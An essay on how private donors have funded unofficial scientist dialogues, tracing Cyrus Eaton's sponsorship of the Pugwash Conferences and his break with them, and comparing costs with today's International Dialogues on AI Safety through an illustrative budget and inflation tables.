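# Private philanthropy as sponsor of scientist dialogues, from Pugwash to AI safety

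## What does a dialogue between scientists cost, and who can pay?

A scientist dialogue is a series of unofficial meetings in which scientists from rival or distrustful countries discuss a shared danger. The best-known series, on nuclear weapons, began in 1957, and a newer one, on artificial intelligence, began in 2023. The scientists who attend cannot sign agreements for their governments. Someone has to cover their travel and lodging, and the sponsors, who may give money, premises or staff, have often been private.

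Diplomats call such meetings Track II, meaning unofficial talks between influential private citizens of different countries. Track I is official negotiation, and Track 1.5 covers unofficial talks that officials also attend. The tracks differ in authority. When the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese Vice-Premier, He Lifeng, in September 2026, the two countries agreed to keep talking about AI safety and proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Officials can make such commitments for a state, while scientists at a Track II meeting can only suggest them, though neither government then has to defend the suggestions.

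An academic conference is also unofficial, but researchers submit papers to it and almost anyone who pays the fee can attend. *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) describes how the nuclear scientists met by invitation only and hoped to pass their findings discreetly to governments. Before flying to the 1960 meeting in Moscow, the economist Thomas Schelling called it a "candid, rather private affair" and said it would be mostly round-table talk, with the participants settling the agenda on arrival (Woodroe, 1960, *Four Professors Go to Parley In U.S.S.R*). This kind of privacy is bad for income, because an organiser can hardly charge admission to 30 busy people who were picked by hand.

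The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs are named after the village in Nova Scotia where 22 scientists, four of them from the Soviet Union, met in July 1957. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes the conferences as a rare channel between scientists of East and West. In 1995 the organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had long served as its secretary general. Pugwash still exists, though Christiansen and Simonen (2025) concede in *Pugwash in the 21st Century* that it is "hardly a household name".

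The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists from China, the West and elsewhere to discuss extreme risks from AI. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting in October 2023, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). A US nonprofit, the Safe AI Forum (SAIF), now runs the series.

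### What the money buys

Travel was the obvious expense in the early years, and it limited who could come. Most scientists could not afford to go abroad, and each national Pugwash group paid for its own members. The Continuing Committee, the small international body that ran the conferences, tried to top up the fares of people with no other source of money. It often fell short, and scientists from remote countries stayed away, according to the historical review that Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, summarises. For the 1958 conference in Austria, the Americans had to solicit donations for their travel. About a dozen sponsors gave a total of $24,000, as the historian Carola Sachse recounts in Kraft and Sachse (2020), *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy*.

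The next expenses are lodging, meals, meeting rooms and interpreters. Their cost varies with the organizers' taste and the generosity of hosts. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, IDAIS met in 2024 at the Aman Summer Palace, a luxury hotel in Beijing, and later that year in a house in Venice owned by the Berggruen Institute, a private think tank.

A secretariat is less visible and easier to leave out of a budget. At the second Pugwash conference, in 1958, Eaton's assistant Betty Royon and the radiobiologist Patricia Lindop led the overnight typing of each day's proceedings so that everyone had them the next morning. The office processed nearly 1,000 pages. In July 1959 the scientists met in Baden, near Vienna, without Eaton's money or staff. Rotblat later judged that meeting less effective, "probably because of the lack of proper organization". That is one organiser's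 opinion of one meeting, and the official test-ban talks in Geneva had just reached deadlock, which would have soured the mood however well the meeting was organised. But the scientists returned to Eaton's premises and typists the following month.

Dialogues also take work between meetings. In March 1969 the physicist Bernard Feld, a leader of the American group, sent colleagues the agenda for that year's conference at Sochi, on the Black Sea, which a committee had travelled to Moscow the week before to draw up. In the memo, which survives in *Nineteenth Conference, Sochi, USSR, 1969 February-1971 January* (1969), Feld also lists smaller symposia and warns that detailed planning for the 1970 conference has to start. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) collects best practices for today's organisers from similar earlier events and from writing on Track II. Heide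 later co-founded SAIF.

Follow-up with governments can cost almost nothing or a great deal. After the 1958 conference, Jerome Wiesner, an American engineer who sat on the President's Science Advisory Committee, reported to the committee and the President. Where no participant has that kind of access, staff must travel to capitals and ask for appointments.

### An illustrative budget

Suppose 30 scientists meet for four days in a European city. Twenty fly in from North America and China and ten from elsewhere in Europe. Four organisers join them, and the talks run in English and Chinese. Four days is realistic, since IDAIS met in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The prices are round guesses for 2026, not based on any organiser's accounts.

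| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Long-haul flights, business class | 20 × $5,000 | $100,000 |
| Flights within Europe | 10 × $800 | $8,000 |
| Scientists' rooms and meals | 30 people × 5 nights × $400 | $60,000 |
| Organisers' travel, rooms and meals | 4 × $3,500 | $14,000 |
| Interpreters | 4 people × 4 days × $1,200 | $19,200 |
| Interpreting booths and headsets | 4 days × $2,000 | $8,000 |
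| Meeting rooms | 4 days × $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Translation of papers | 50,000 words × $0.20 | $10,000 |
| Contingency | 10% of the above | $23,920 |
| Total | | $263,120 |

The total comes to nearly $8,800 per person. Flights affect it most. If the 20 long-haul travellers fly economy at $1,500 each, the total falls to about $186,000. A host that provides the scientists' lodging and meals and the meeting rooms saves the organiser $88,000, a third of the original total, without giving any cash.

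These costs do not include salaries. A permanent staff of four, at $150,000 each including taxes and benefits, would add $600,000 a year. Allowing $100,000 for an office, accounts, insurance and legal advice, and $60,000 for a dozen trips to see officials and future participants, brings the yearly overhead to $760,000. The dialogue would then cost about $1.02 million a year with one meeting, or about $1.29 million with two. In a one-meeting year, a donor who pays only for the meeting would cover about a quarter of the total.

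These series also run for years. The technology-policy specialist R. David Edelman had taken part in a Track II dialogue on AI and national security for seven years when Brookings published *From Geneva* (2026). Seven years of the imaginary dialogue above would cost a little over $7 million.

### Old dollars and new ones

Comparing these sums with Cold War grants requires adjusting for inflation. Each factor below is the average US consumer price index for 2026 divided by the average for the earlier year. The 2026 average, 330, is an assumption because the year is not yet complete.

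| Dollars of | Index (1982–84 = 100) | Multiply by | $10,000 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 28.9 | 11.4 | $114,000 |
| 1965 | 31.5 | 10.5 | $105,000 |
| 1985 | 107.6 | 3.1 | $31,000 |

If the true 2026 average is three points higher or lower, each factor changes by about one per cent. A larger distortion arises because the things dialogues buy have not risen in price at the same rate as consumer goods in general. Since the 1950s, air fares have risen more slowly and professional salaries faster, so the factors overstate the present value of an old travel grant and understate that of an old payroll.

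The $24,000 for American travel in 1958 is about $274,000 in 2026 dollars, slightly more than the cost of the whole illustrative meeting. In 1963, the American Pugwash group estimated that it needed $50,000 a year. Karnofsky converted that to $410,511 in 2019 dollars, which is about $530,000 today. In most years the group operated on roughly half its target. In October 1965 it had $12,418, expected another $5,000, and had $26,450 in upcoming bills. The shortfall of about $9,000 would be about $95,000 today.

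Those figures are small, even though they cover only one national group and leave out the central office in London, which had its own money troubles. Karnofsky doubted that eminent scientists running an influential dialogue would now struggle to raise half a million dollars a year. He is probably right that philanthropy has enough money, but a dialogue also needs a funder whom both sides will tolerate.

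### Who can pay, and how it looks from the other side

A government is the obvious sponsor because it has the money and its interest gives the scientists some hope of being heard. But the other side may see the scientists as its spokesmen. At the 1958 conference, the chemist Aleksandr Topchiev, who headed the Soviet delegation, read out a telegram of welcome from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Some Western scientists took it as proof that the Soviet delegates merely repeated their government's position. Topchiev replied that it showed how much influence Soviet scientists had, and official backing is consistent with either interpretation.

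The meaning of a host country's funding depends on the country. Austria, neutral since 1955, supported the 1958 conference with public funds, and its president spoke at the closing ceremony in Vienna. A small neutral state gains prestige from such an event and has little stake in who wins the argument. A host from one of the rival powers sends a stronger signal. IDAIS held its second meeting with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute with government backing, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Such a partner suggests to foreign guests that the Chinese authorities accept the talks, but it may also make them wonder whether someone is monitoring the discussions.

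Academies of science with similar names can be very different bodies. Feld's committee worked from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private learned society, while Topchiev was a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, a state institution that took instructions from the Communist Party.

Companies can provide venues as well as money, and even government officials accept them. Bessent and He, for example, met at the headquarters of the bank JPMorgan Chase. But an AI developer that pays for a dialogue about AI is helping to fund a discussion of limits on its own products, so participants from rival firms or countries have reason to ask what it expects in return.

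Scientists can also fund the dialogue themselves. By 1977, annual dues from national and regional groups supported the Pugwash secretariat. This kind of funding arouses the least suspicion, but it favours scientists from rich institutions. In its newsletter that year, Pugwash (1977) asked for prompt payment because postal, printing and travel costs were rising, and for separate funds to bring colleagues from developing countries who could not otherwise attend.

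That leaves private donors, who can act quickly and without a parliamentary vote. Their money also lets scientists say truthfully that no government sent them. But a donor's opinions and reputation come with the gift, as the American Pugwash scientists discovered with Eaton.

Sharing the cost among several funders is one way around these problems. The South African news site IT-Online reported that participants at the 2024 IDAIS meeting in Venice wanted a wide range of governments and philanthropists to fund research on verifying AI safety claims, so that the research would be independent and credible. The same reasoning applies to the meetings themselves, though the participants were speaking only of research. But every extra funder means another application and another report.

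### The Soviet side of the bill

During the Cold War, Soviet and Western scientists came to Pugwash conferences by different routes. The historian Fabian Lüscher, writing in Kraft and Sachse, uses the Soviet Academy's archives to trace the Soviet route. The Communist Party's Central Committee approved the four-person delegation of 1957. One of the four, officially Topchiev's translator, was also watching the meeting for the KGB. Before the next conference the delegates received twelve pages of directives on what to argue, and afterwards Topchiev reported to the Academy's leadership. The Academy hosted the 1960 conference in Moscow.

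The Soviet state very probably paid for its scientists' travel, because national groups paid for their own scientists and the Soviet group belonged to a state academy. The 1957 meeting may be an exception. Eaton offered to fly in participants from every country, so he may have paid for the first Soviet delegation to cross the Atlantic.

The American scientists did not need a party committee's approval, but they had to raise the money for their travel. Their attendance depended on whether an appeal to donors had gone well that year, while a Soviet delegation could count on funding for as long as the leadership saw some use in the talks. In their reports home, Soviet scientists stressed that they had kept to the party line and that the meetings were good for propaganda, which Lüscher interprets as a condition of being allowed to continue. An American organiser writing to a foundation also had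 to persuade a funder, but could try another foundation if one refused.

### The forms a gift can take

Most of the private donors in this history are grantmaking foundations, which give money to other organisations from an endowment or from a living donor's wealth. An operating foundation spends mainly on programmes it runs itself.

A project grant pays for one activity, such as a conference, and the organiser must usually return any unspent money or renegotiate its use. Core support pays for an organisation's general running costs. In the illustrative budget, a project grant would cover the $263,120 meeting, but only core support would reliably cover the $760,000 for staff, office and trips. Donors find it easier to get excited about a conference, which they can see and put their name to, than about rent and bookkeeping, which the organisation must also pay for to prepare the next conference.

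A new dialogue may not be a legal entity, which makes it hard to hold a bank account or employ anyone. An established charity can act as its fiscal sponsor, receiving and administering money for the project, usually for a fee, and taking legal responsibility for it. While the arrangement lasts, the sponsor's board has the final say over the money. SAIF began under the sponsorship of FAR.AI, a US nonprofit that does AI safety research, and became independent in the second half of 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. This allowed SAIF to hold its first meetings before it had its own legal identity.

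An endowment is money that the owner invests, spending only part of the return each year. It frees a dialogue from annual fundraising, but it must be large. At a spending rate of four per cent, the imaginary dialogue with one meeting a year would need an endowment of about $25.6 million.

A dialogue without an endowment depends on renewed grants, and foundations' programmes "change focus periodically", as Colin Campbell, the president of the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, wrote in his introduction to a survey of foundations' work on security. A funder that leaves in an orderly way announces that its last grant is final, so that the organisation has a year or more to find another funder or cut its costs.

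## Why did Pugwash take Cyrus Eaton's money and then drop him?

The Pugwash scientists ended their relationship with Cyrus Eaton in the newspapers, three years after he had paid for their first conference. Eaton himself never announced a final grant.

Eaton came from the village of Pugwash, studied at McMaster University in Canada and went into business in Cleveland after getting to know John D. Rockefeller. He made about $100 million in utilities, cars and steel and lost most of it in the Depression. According to Nickerson (2013), in *Taking a Stand*, he recovered in the 1940s by staking $40 million on a risky iron mine in northern Ontario. By the mid-1950s he was running the Chesapeake and Ohio Railway. In December 1954, on his 71st birthday, he announced that he would turn his house in Pugwash into a "Thinkers' Lodge", where intellectuals from many countries could discuss current problems.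 Zaidi (2023), in *The Pugwash scientists’ conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the clash of internationalisms, 1954–1961*, treats this as the start of Eaton's peace work, seven months before he had any contact with the nuclear scientists.

### The offer and its terms

On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell released the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, which warned about nuclear war and called for a conference of scientists. Ten scientists, most of them Nobel laureates, had signed it with him. According to *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse 2020), Eaton wrote to Russell on 13 July, offering to pay for the conference if it took place at his lodge. The Greek shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis made a similar offer, but wanted the scientists to meet in Monte Carlo.

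Accounts differ on when Eaton set his condition. The Russell Archives' summary of the July letter, in *BRACERS Record Detail for 7506* (2014), mentions only that he offered Pugwash as a location. Nickerson's source for the condition is a letter of December 1956. Eaton may have suggested Pugwash at first, then insisted on it once the scientists needed him.

Russell and his colleagues in London accepted neither offer. Outsiders would find it hard to tell a conference held at a donor's house from the donor's own conference, even if his condition about the venue gave him no say in the agenda. The organisers hoped for donors who attached no conditions, and they planned to meet in New Delhi in January 1957, just after the Indian Science Congress. Leading Indian scientists and the prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, were enthusiastic, but the plan collapsed when the Suez crisis made travel precarious.

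By September 1956 Russell and Rotblat had decided to approach Eaton, and Russell wrote to him on 19 November. The catalogue entry *BRACERS Record Detail for 54607* (2000) records that the next day Eaton sent Russell a clipping from the *Toronto Daily Star* in which Eaton told the West to stop goading Russia and China. So the organisers knew something of his politics before they took his money.

The scientists also foresaw the trouble over publicity. McMaster University's *there are many advantages in holding the meeting in Canada* reproduces the letter of 9 January 1957 in which Rotblat advised Russell to accept. Rotblat wrote that he and two colleagues were "a little bit worried" about Eaton's ideas for publicity and were drafting a letter asking him to leave it to the delegates. In the end they told Eaton that nobody was to confuse their meeting with his own seminars, and that they would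 control its proceedings and publicity. In his official history of 1962, Rotblat added that Eaton had promised to give the money anonymously, though he could hardly have stayed anonymous while hosting two dozen foreigners in his home village. If Eaton broke the terms, the scientists could only refuse his next gift, and they had no other donor.

### What Eaton supplied

For the 1957 conference Eaton flew the participants to Montreal and took them on to Pugwash by private plane and car. The lodge had only fifteen rooms, so some guests slept in private railway cars and others in village homes. They met in a Masonic hall that doubled as a schoolroom, on chairs borrowed from around the village. Anne Eaton (1957), who acted as hostess and married Cyrus soon afterwards, described the week in a letter to her father. Local women served dinner in a converted lobster factory, supervised by a major-domo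 on loan from the Canadian National Railway. After the first dinner the Soviet delegate Topchiev asked for a game of croquet and played against his host.

Eaton's hospitality was part of the format of the early Pugwash meetings. His previous conferences at the lodge had also mixed closed discussions with boating and games, and the guests had spoken for themselves and not for their institutions. Russell later gave this resemblance as one reason for accepting Eaton's offer. The scientists chose their own agenda and participants, but Zaidi shows that Eaton contributed a good deal to the relaxed setting, which histories of Pugwash often credit for the success of the early meetings.

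Historians disagree about how many conferences Eaton paid for in full. Zaidi says he paid for the first three and part of two more. Sachse says he paid for the first two, but she also reports that the Eatons "took care of everything" at the fifth. Her account fits better with the Austrian public funding of the third conference and with the American organisers' own account from 1960, which credited him with three conferences in Canada. Eaton therefore paid in full for the first, second and fifth conferences.

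| Conference | Who paid | What Eaton's office did |
|---|---|---|
| Pugwash, July 1957 | Eaton | Hosting, secretariat, proceedings |
| Lac Beauport, Quebec, March 1958 | Eaton | Secretariat, proceedings |
| Kitzbühel and Vienna, September 1958 | Austrian public funds; donors covered American travel, with $10,000 of the $24,000 from Eaton | Back office at his expense, proceedings |
| Baden, near Vienna, summer 1959 | Others | Nothing at the meeting; introduction to the proceedings afterwards |
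| Pugwash, August 1959 | Eaton | Hosting, secretariat, proceedings |

Nobody seems to have estimated how much the support from Eaton's Cleveland office was worth. Betty Royon and her secretaries there worked for the scientists during and between conferences. They compiled the proceedings, usually several hundred pages, and mailed them to past participants and to heads of state or government.

After the Vienna conference, Royon's office also sent a questionnaire to 35,000 scientists around the world, asking what Pugwash should do next. Sachse doubts that anyone but Royon could have organised the mailing. The Academy of Sciences handled the roughly 5,000 copies that went to the Soviet Union, where 83 per cent of recipients replied, compared with 20 per cent in Western countries. Most of the Westerners who answered wanted small conferences or study groups on specific problems, while the Soviet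 scientists overwhelmingly wanted large open meetings to influence public opinion. Because the Soviet answers came through a state institution, they are better evidence of official policy than of what individual scientists thought.

At Baden, the committee tried to manage without all this. The meeting was deliberately small. Rotblat blamed its weakness on poor organisation, but he also described "very heated" sessions between Americans and Soviets about the test-ban talks. He put the quarrel down, rather vaguely, to the two countries' different ways of handling reports of official negotiations. Sachse suggests that Royon's staff would have reduced such misunderstandings. The scientists went back to Pugwash that August mainly because they were short of money.

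### How the separation failed

Eaton kept running his own conferences at the lodge and also called them Pugwash conferences. A week after the scientists left in July 1957, college presidents and deans arrived for the next two meetings. In August 1958 he hosted British and American humanities academics, who issued a "Pugwash Statement" on the atomic danger. Eaton sent it to the United Nations, and an official replied, in a letter held in the NCBS Archives, that the statement was now on the Disarmament Commission's list of communications. A diplomat reading that list could not easily tell that the nuclear scientists had no part in the statement.

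Eaton did little to clear up the confusion. In April 1958 he sent out a mass mailing in the name of the "Second Pugwash Conference of Nuclear Scientists", enclosing a newspaper article, according to the catalogue entry *BRACERS Record Detail for 132045* (2019). But the scientists also contributed to the confusion. They called their meeting in Austria the Third Pugwash Conference, although it was 3,000 miles from the village. Eugene Rabinowitch, a biophysicist who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and was then the only American on the Continuing Committee, had been complaining since November 1957 about Eaton's "drum beating" in the press, but his colleagues felt in those years that any publicity was better than none. In a March 1959 circular to fellow scientists, the Pugwash Continuing Committee (1959) said the conferences were named after Eaton's birthplace and credited his financial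 support.

In May 1958 Eaton gave Mike Wallace an interview on national prime-time television in the United States. He began with the success of the scientists' conferences, then compared the FBI with the Gestapo. Francis Walter, who chaired the House Committee on Un-American Activities, announced that he would subpoena Eaton. A month later no subpoena had come, so Eaton travelled to Washington and argued with Walter in person. Most newspapers sided with Eaton as a defender of free speech. Eaton, a millionaire with his own press office, could enjoy such a fight, but it alarmed scientists who hoped to advise the government.

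Eaton's friendship with Khrushchev was harder to defend. Eaton had sent him the proceedings of the Lac Beauport conference, and Khrushchev replied at the end of May 1958 with praise for the scientists and for Eaton. The committee had decided to publish nothing from the conference, but within days Eaton issued a public statement about it and the letter. That September he and Anne visited Khrushchev in Moscow, then went straight to the scientists' meeting in Austria. The American press paid more attention to the visit than to the conference. In Vienna he insisted on giving one of the closing speeches, in the ceremonial hall of the Austrian Academy of Sciences.

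Eaton's critics accused him of breaking the Logan Act, a 1799 law that forbids private citizens to deal with foreign governments to defeat American policy. Senator Thomas Dodd, whose subcommittee later published a hostile report on Pugwash, raised the threat of the Logan Act again in 1960. Eaton answered in a speech in Prague, where he was receiving an honorary doctorate, and cited the Pugwash scientists as authority for his warnings about nuclear war. The administration does not seem to have thought him dangerous. The State Department let him have his passport, and during these years the government was secretly building a nuclear bunker under a hotel his railway owned.

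Eaton also tried to steer the organisation. He wanted philosophers, historians and theologians to join the scientists, and he offered to recruit a Canadian "committee of sponsors" from business, finance and journalism. In September 1959, a month after paying for the fifth conference, he telegraphed Russell and then the rest of the committee to urge an immediate statement endorsing Khrushchev's proposals for universal disarmament. Rabinowitch replied that the conferences could bring together scientists from both sides only if they showed "self-restraint in public statements". None of Eaton's requests succeeded, and there is no sign that he threatened to withhold money over them. He seems to have influenced newspaper readers' impressions of the scientists' views more than the scientists' own statements.

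### Why the break came in 1960

The committee's own aims had changed since it took Eaton's money. At its first meeting, in December 1957, it wanted to influence governments, give scientists a channel of communication and educate the public. It planned small private meetings for the first two purposes and large public conferences for the third. By May 1959 Rabinowitch was describing Pugwash partly as an indirect channel between governments, which could not work without the trust of the "establishments". He wanted fewer campaigners at the private meetings and more people like the strategist Amrom Katz of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. A movement that wanted attention could use, or at least tolerate, a patron who insulted the Secretary of State on television, but he was a serious problem for a group that wanted the Secretary's advisers to attend.

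Eaton had also begun to cost the scientists money. A few months before June 1960, the Ford Foundation refused to support Pugwash and a conference it was planning in India. Zaidi found two reasons in the committee's papers. Ford considered Pugwash "too political", partly because of Eaton's statements, and it thought Eaton was already giving the scientists enough money. The second reason must have galled the scientists, who had been trying to replace him for two years.

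In May 1960 Russell's wife, Edith, found that the proceedings of the Baden conference had an introduction, prepared in Eaton's office, that called him the "founder of the Pugwash movement". Baden was the conference he had not paid for. She wrote to Rotblat demanding that he send every participant a statement of the historical facts. That month the Soviet news agency announced that Eaton had won the Lenin Peace Prize. A summit in Paris then collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane, and Khrushchev publicly insulted President Eisenhower. On 19 May, before leaving Paris, Khrushchev waited on the airport's red carpet for the Eatons' delayed flight, gave Anne a bouquet and talked with the couple for twenty minutes in front of the cameras.

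The Continuing Committee met in London from 21 to 23 June and spent much of the three days discussing Eaton. Rotblat told his colleagues that the time had come for "a weakening of the relationship", but they were afraid of handling it clumsily. The British physicist Cecil Powell wanted to avoid a formal break, since Eaton had influence with newspapers and officials and might become an enemy. They agreed to write "a true history of Pugwash" to correct the belief that Eaton had founded the movement, and they discussed how to replace Royon as secretary. Her successor was to be Vladimir Pavlichenko, a Soviet translator who worked for the KGB. The choice suggests that the Americans feared association with Eaton more than association with the KGB, though newspapers did not report Pavlichenko's KGB work.

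The Soviet members thought the others were overreacting. Topchiev told them that a good public relations officer could correct any false impressions. The physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn remarked that if Eaton distorted the truth about the conferences, so did the committee, which called them meetings of scientists when this was not always strictly true. Both men came from a country where the press was not hostile and Eaton was popular. Sachse explains that Eaton was also useful to Khrushchev, who hoped that having an American capitalist as sponsor would answer the charge that Pugwash was a communist front, but in the United States his sponsorship strengthened that charge.

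The committee had already moved the next conference, in Moscow, from April to September 1960 because too few well-connected Americans had accepted. Over the summer several more withdrew, nervous about visiting Moscow during a presidential election campaign, and Rotblat had to postpone it again. At an emergency meeting in London on 10 September, Jerome Wiesner, who would soon become President Kennedy's science adviser, explained the "politically embarrassing situation" to a bewildered Topchiev. He said the Americans had spent two years trying to win their government's support for Pugwash and now seemed close to getting it. He wanted as little publicity as possible without giving an impression of complete secrecy.

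The organisers had begun describing their meetings as "private but not secret" at Baden, where journalists pestered the participants for interviews. The scientists met behind closed doors and sent the proceedings to all past participants and to heads of state, but not to the press. Eaton took every chance to speak publicly in Vienna, which made this rule almost impossible to keep. Topchiev thought it impossible not to invite him to the Moscow meeting, so at Topchiev's suggestion the committee added two rules to restrain him. The invitations would separate participants from "honorary guests", and nobody was to issue any publicity without consulting the committee.

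### The letter and the Moscow conference

On 13 September the news agency UPI reported that the next session of "his" (Eaton's) conference would be in Moscow because the State Department would not admit physicists from communist China. Without waiting for Moscow, the three American members of the committee by then, Rabinowitch, Harrison Brown (a nuclear chemist) and Bentley Glass (a geneticist), answered with a letter to the editor. The *Washington Post* printed it on 24 September, and the Federation of American Scientists reprinted it in its October newsletter. It also appeared in the *Bulletin*, which Rabinowitch edited.

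In the letter, the three acknowledged Eaton's payments but denied that he had started the conferences or had any say in their content. They explained that the Soviet scientists had offered to host because every earlier conference had been in the West. They wrote that Eaton's "increasingly active and controversial role in political affairs" made the scientists' work impossible. In future he could attend as a guest, but not as a sponsor or active participant. They also suggested a new name for the conferences.

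Eaton did not reply in public, but on 14 November he complained to Russell that the three had disavowed him while claiming to speak for all the Pugwash scientists. He added that Wiesner and the chemist Paul Doty had been "active collaborators" without signing, according to the summary in *BRACERS Record Detail for 117439*. Eaton was angry and this is only his account, but Wiesner's remarks in London make it plausible. Rabinowitch wrote to Eaton privately that the scientists resented being treated as a baseball team he owned. Eaton was still writing to Russell and Rotblat in 1961, and in 1968 he helped pay for McMaster University's purchase of Russell's papers, according to the university's *Epilogue*.

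The Moscow conference finally opened at the end of November 1960, after the election, and Eaton attended. The publicity rules, which were meant to protect the scientists' independence, held partly because Soviet censors controlled the press. Most participants considered the conference a great success, and Wiesner and others close to the incoming Kennedy administration met their Soviet counterparts there.

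The committee found it harder to drop the name "Pugwash" than to drop Eaton. In June it had rejected "The Russell–Einstein Union of Scientists", and in Moscow Topchiev insisted that nobody raise the question of the name in front of the participants. Wayland Young, a British writer and peer whom the committee had appointed as its public relations officer, tried to introduce "Conferences on Science and World Affairs", or COSWA. The 1962 conference in London settled on a compromise, "Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs", which each national group could shorten as it liked. The Americans used "Conferences on Science and World Affairs", while almost everyone else used "Pugwash".

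### Two readings of the break

Sachse thinks Eaton and Pugwash were incompatible. Both wanted to prevent nuclear war, but Eaton worked through publicity and provocation, while the scientists had to be discreet if governments were to use them as a channel. American anti-communism turned this difference of style into a crisis. On her reading, Pugwash could reach Washington only on the terms the Americans set in 1960, which excluded Eaton.

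Zaidi gives Eaton's ideas more credit. He describes two kinds of internationalism competing for one set of conferences. Eaton believed that educated people of every sort, not only scientists, could overcome the division of the world by meeting. Rabinowitch and Rotblat believed that natural scientists had a special authority, which they would lose if they mixed with philosophers or joined general appeals for peace. Rabinowitch and Rotblat won, and Rotblat's 1962 history traces Pugwash from the atomic scientists' movement of the 1940s through Russell's manifesto, reducing Eaton to one of several possible funders. Zaidi points out that this account also tidied up the attendance at the first conference. The usual figure of 22 scientists includes a law professor and leaves out Eric Burhop, a left-wing physicist whom the organisers agreed not to count so that the meeting would look more moderate.

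The evidence for an edited history is strong, since the committee's minutes of June 1960 record the decision to write one. British Pugwash's *What is Pugwash?* still introduces Eaton as a philanthropist who offered to host the first conference in the town of his birth. But Eaton's claim to be the founder was false, and correcting it was not the same as erasing him. The minutes and letters support Sachse on the cause of the break. The committee talked about newspapers, grants and the American election far more than about philosophers, and Zaidi himself says that Eaton's wish to include the humanities was not the main source of friction. Zaidi's account is better at explaining why the two sides could not compromise. If the dispute had been only about Eaton's manners, hiring a public relations officer might have been enough to settle it, as Topchiev thought.

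Zaidi also points to a benefit of Eaton's involvement that the Americans had little reason to notice. Recent research suggests that China's government welcomed Pugwash partly because of Eaton's speeches and because a Chinese scholar had attended one of his earlier conferences. His opinions were an asset in Moscow and Peking, even though they made him a liability in Washington. Dropping him also didn't free the scientists from outside pressure. Sachse notes that once the British government had come to value the conferences, the Foreign Office tried to influence who went and what they said.

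Topchiev held that there would have been no meetings without Eaton, and Sachse thinks he was "absolutely right". This is hard to dispute for the first two conferences. The Indian plan had fallen through, and Nickerson says the organisers had exhausted their other options, though Onassis might still have paid if they had been willing to meet in a casino town. The claim is weaker for later conferences, because Austria paid for most of the third and the Baden conference went ahead without him. Finding participants was another obstacle. The organisers invited 64 people to the first conference, and only 30 accepted. In April 1957, with Eaton's support secured, Rotblat told Russell that he was less worried about money than about how few scientists had replied.

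## What did the Ford Foundation pay for in the 1960s and 1970s?

When the American Pugwash scientists dropped Eaton, they needed many small donors to replace him. Bernard Feld, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), did most of the fundraising. The historian Paul Rubinson, writing in Kraft and Sachse, reconstructs the group's finances from Feld's papers. In September 1962 the group had $35,805. The Danforth Foundation had given $5,000, the Edgar Stern Family Fund $3,000, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace $2,500, the Christopher Reynolds Foundation $2,000 and Eaton $1,200.

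In the early 1960s the group resolved to take no more money from Eaton, but it did not follow this very strictly. Anne Eaton gave $500 in 1963. In 1967 John Voss, the executive officer of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, was raising money for a conference in Ronneby, Sweden, and wondered whether Eaton was among the "untouchables". Eaton apparently was not, because Voss asked him for $10,000.

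### Thirty applications

In June 1963 Feld wrote that the group had "practically no funds at hand". The Academy had recently set up a Pugwash committee under him, and it tried to raise $200,000, enough for four years at the group's target of $50,000 a year. It approached about thirty foundations. Feld counted fifteen as "flops", and seven of the nine still undecided later refused.

The Rockefeller Foundation said it did not support conferences. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation would not "bump" projects it already had under review. Harrison Brown, one of the three scientists who had signed the letter against Eaton, found the larger foundations "jittery and reluctant to help". By 1965 Feld was complaining that most of the old supporters now spent their money on civil rights. Rubinson thinks anti-communism contributed to the group's poor standing with American officials, and it may have frightened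 donors too. None of the refusals he quotes mentions it, though a foundation would be unlikely to give that reason in a letter.

| Date | US Pugwash's position |
|---|---|
| September 1962 | $35,805 in hand |
| 1963 | Estimated need of $50,000 a year |
| 1964 | Income of $21,000, all but $500 of it spent |
| October 1965 | $27,794 received and $15,376 spent so far; a shortfall of about $9,000 expected, even with $5,000 due from the Reynolds Foundation |
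| March 1966 | $45,000 in hand |
| January 1970 | $20,000 from Ford, but a $4,000 deficit carried over, $20,000 of travel to pay for and $10,000 due to London |

The Reynolds Foundation and the Stern fund each pledged $5,000 a year for four years, which kept the group going. The Academy added $10,000 from its research funds in 1964. Past participants gave smaller amounts, including $25 from the physicist Freeman Dyson in 1963 and a combined $425 from seventeen people in 1965.

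The jump between October 1965 and March 1966 came at about the time the Ford Foundation increased its support. At one point it was giving US Pugwash about $20,000 a year (roughly $210,000 in 2026 dollars), which was two-fifths of the group's target. The foundation, which Henry and Edsel Ford set up in 1936, had committed $2.65 billion by 1965, according to its *Annual Report 1965*. When McGeorge Bundy became its president in 1966, it was giving away $362 million a year, *Time* reported, of which US Pugwash's share was about one dollar in 18,000.

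### What went unpaid

Most of the group's money went on travel. From April 1963 to May 1964 it spent about $11,000 of its $17,666 on fares, including $6,300 for a single conference in Udaipur, India. In September 1965 Feld estimated that he needed $10,000 for the coming conference in Addis Ababa, much of it for African, Asian and Latin American scientists. The conference was about science in aid of developing countries, so a shortage of travel money threatened to keep away the people it most concerned.

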